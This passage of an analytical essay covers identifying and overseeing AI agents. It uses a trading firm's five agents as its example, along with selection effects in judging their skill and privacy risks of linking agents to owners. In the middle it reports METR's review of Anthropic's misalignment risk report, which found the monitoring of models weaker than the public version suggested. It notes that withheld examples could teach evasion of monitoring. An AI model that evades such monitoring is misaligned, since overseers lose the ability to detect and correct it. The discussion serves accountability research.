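The agents reached their largest holdings on the same day, so the supervisor can see that the firm broke the limit, although no agent held even a third of the limit itself. The supervisor can also check whether the agents traded with each other to create a false impression of demand. But it knows only about the agents the firm registered. If the firm ran a sixth agent through a surrogate, the supervisor would have to find it some other way, for example by tracing payments.

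Linking the agents also helps overseers judge their skill. Suppose an unskilled agent's quarterly return averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the agents' results are independent. One such agent would make 20% or more about 2% of the time. The best of five would do so about 11% of the time, so Agent 1's result is much less impressive to someone who knows about the other four.

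The public learns that the firm made 4%, but not whether one agent earned everything or all five did equally well, so copiers don't know which agent to look for. By the time they see the figure, the trades behind it may be months old. The firm also can't hide its losing agents the way a developer can when it tests 27 variants on a leaderboard and publishes one, so an investor can trust the 4% more than a figure the firm had picked. But the combined result of five unskilled agents would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so 4% isn't much evidence of skill.

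Some people can learn more from the combined result than the firm intended. A client who has money with Agent 1 knows that it made $400,000, so she can subtract that from the combined result and see that the other four agents together made nothing.

Rivals on the exchange see orders but not who placed them. If all five agents react to the same news in the same second with orders of similar sizes, a rival could guess that the orders come from the same firm and start trading against them long before the firm publishes anything.

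The firm may also want to advertise Agent 1. It could ask the supervisor to sign a credential showing clients the agent's return and that it was the best of five. Clients would then know how much luck to allow for, without seeing any trades.

### What a private reviewer adds

An outside reviewer can examine evidence that the public never sees. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

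METR had also seen examples that Anthropic removed from the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If METR is right, people who read only the public version got too favourable an impression of the monitoring and couldn't have discovered this themselves.

Readers of the review still can't check whether METR interpreted the examples correctly or whether Anthropic showed it a fair selection. METR wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A company can have a good reason to withhold such examples, since they might teach somebody how to evade its monitoring, but outsiders can't easily distinguish that motive from a wish to avoid embarrassment.

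A company could reduce the need for trust by publishing a hash of each withheld file, with random text added before hashing so that nobody could guess the contents. If a court or regulator later obtained the file, it could confirm that nobody had altered it since the review. The hashes wouldn't reveal whether the company had left out other files.

### Leaks, favouritism and recognisable habits

A list that links every agent to its owner would attract thieves. Chan and colleagues (2024) warn that a data breach could make IDs public and that a legal investigation could give a government access to them. In the trading example, a thief who broke into the supervisor's system could see all the firm's positions as they changed. One organisation could hold the owners' names and another the trades under code numbers, so that a thief would have to break into both. The overseer could also delete old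 links, but an offender could then avoid being traced by waiting until the links were deleted.

The overseer may also be too friendly with the firms it supervises, or may compete with them, as Amazon does with Perplexity. Where only the overseer has the full record, as at the anonymous poker tables, secrecy protects a bad overseer as well as the agents. An overseer could publish how many complaints it received and how long it took to deal with them, without naming anybody. An independent auditor could examine some cases in full, as long as the auditor chose which ones.

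Surveillance is a more serious objection when agents work for ordinary people. Someone might use the same agent to book a clinic appointment, find a divorce lawyer and apply for a job. A government that could link everything the agent did would have a detailed record of much of that person's life. The 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents can have a large effect, such as in financial transactions. It would let agents without IDs keep using services, perhaps with a limit on how often. That protects privacy, but it would also let the operator with 50 copies use those services without IDs.

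Even if an agent's names are cryptographically unlinkable, people may link them by what the agent does. Researchers can already recognise many AI models by their writing. An agent's writing may reveal less about its operator than a person's writing reveals about them, because thousands of operators use the same model. The operator's prompt, working hours and choice of tasks are more distinctive. Skill can be distinctive too. If only one trader in a small market keeps predicting the price of natural gas correctly, her rivals will recognise her under a new name soon after she starts predicting it correctly again.
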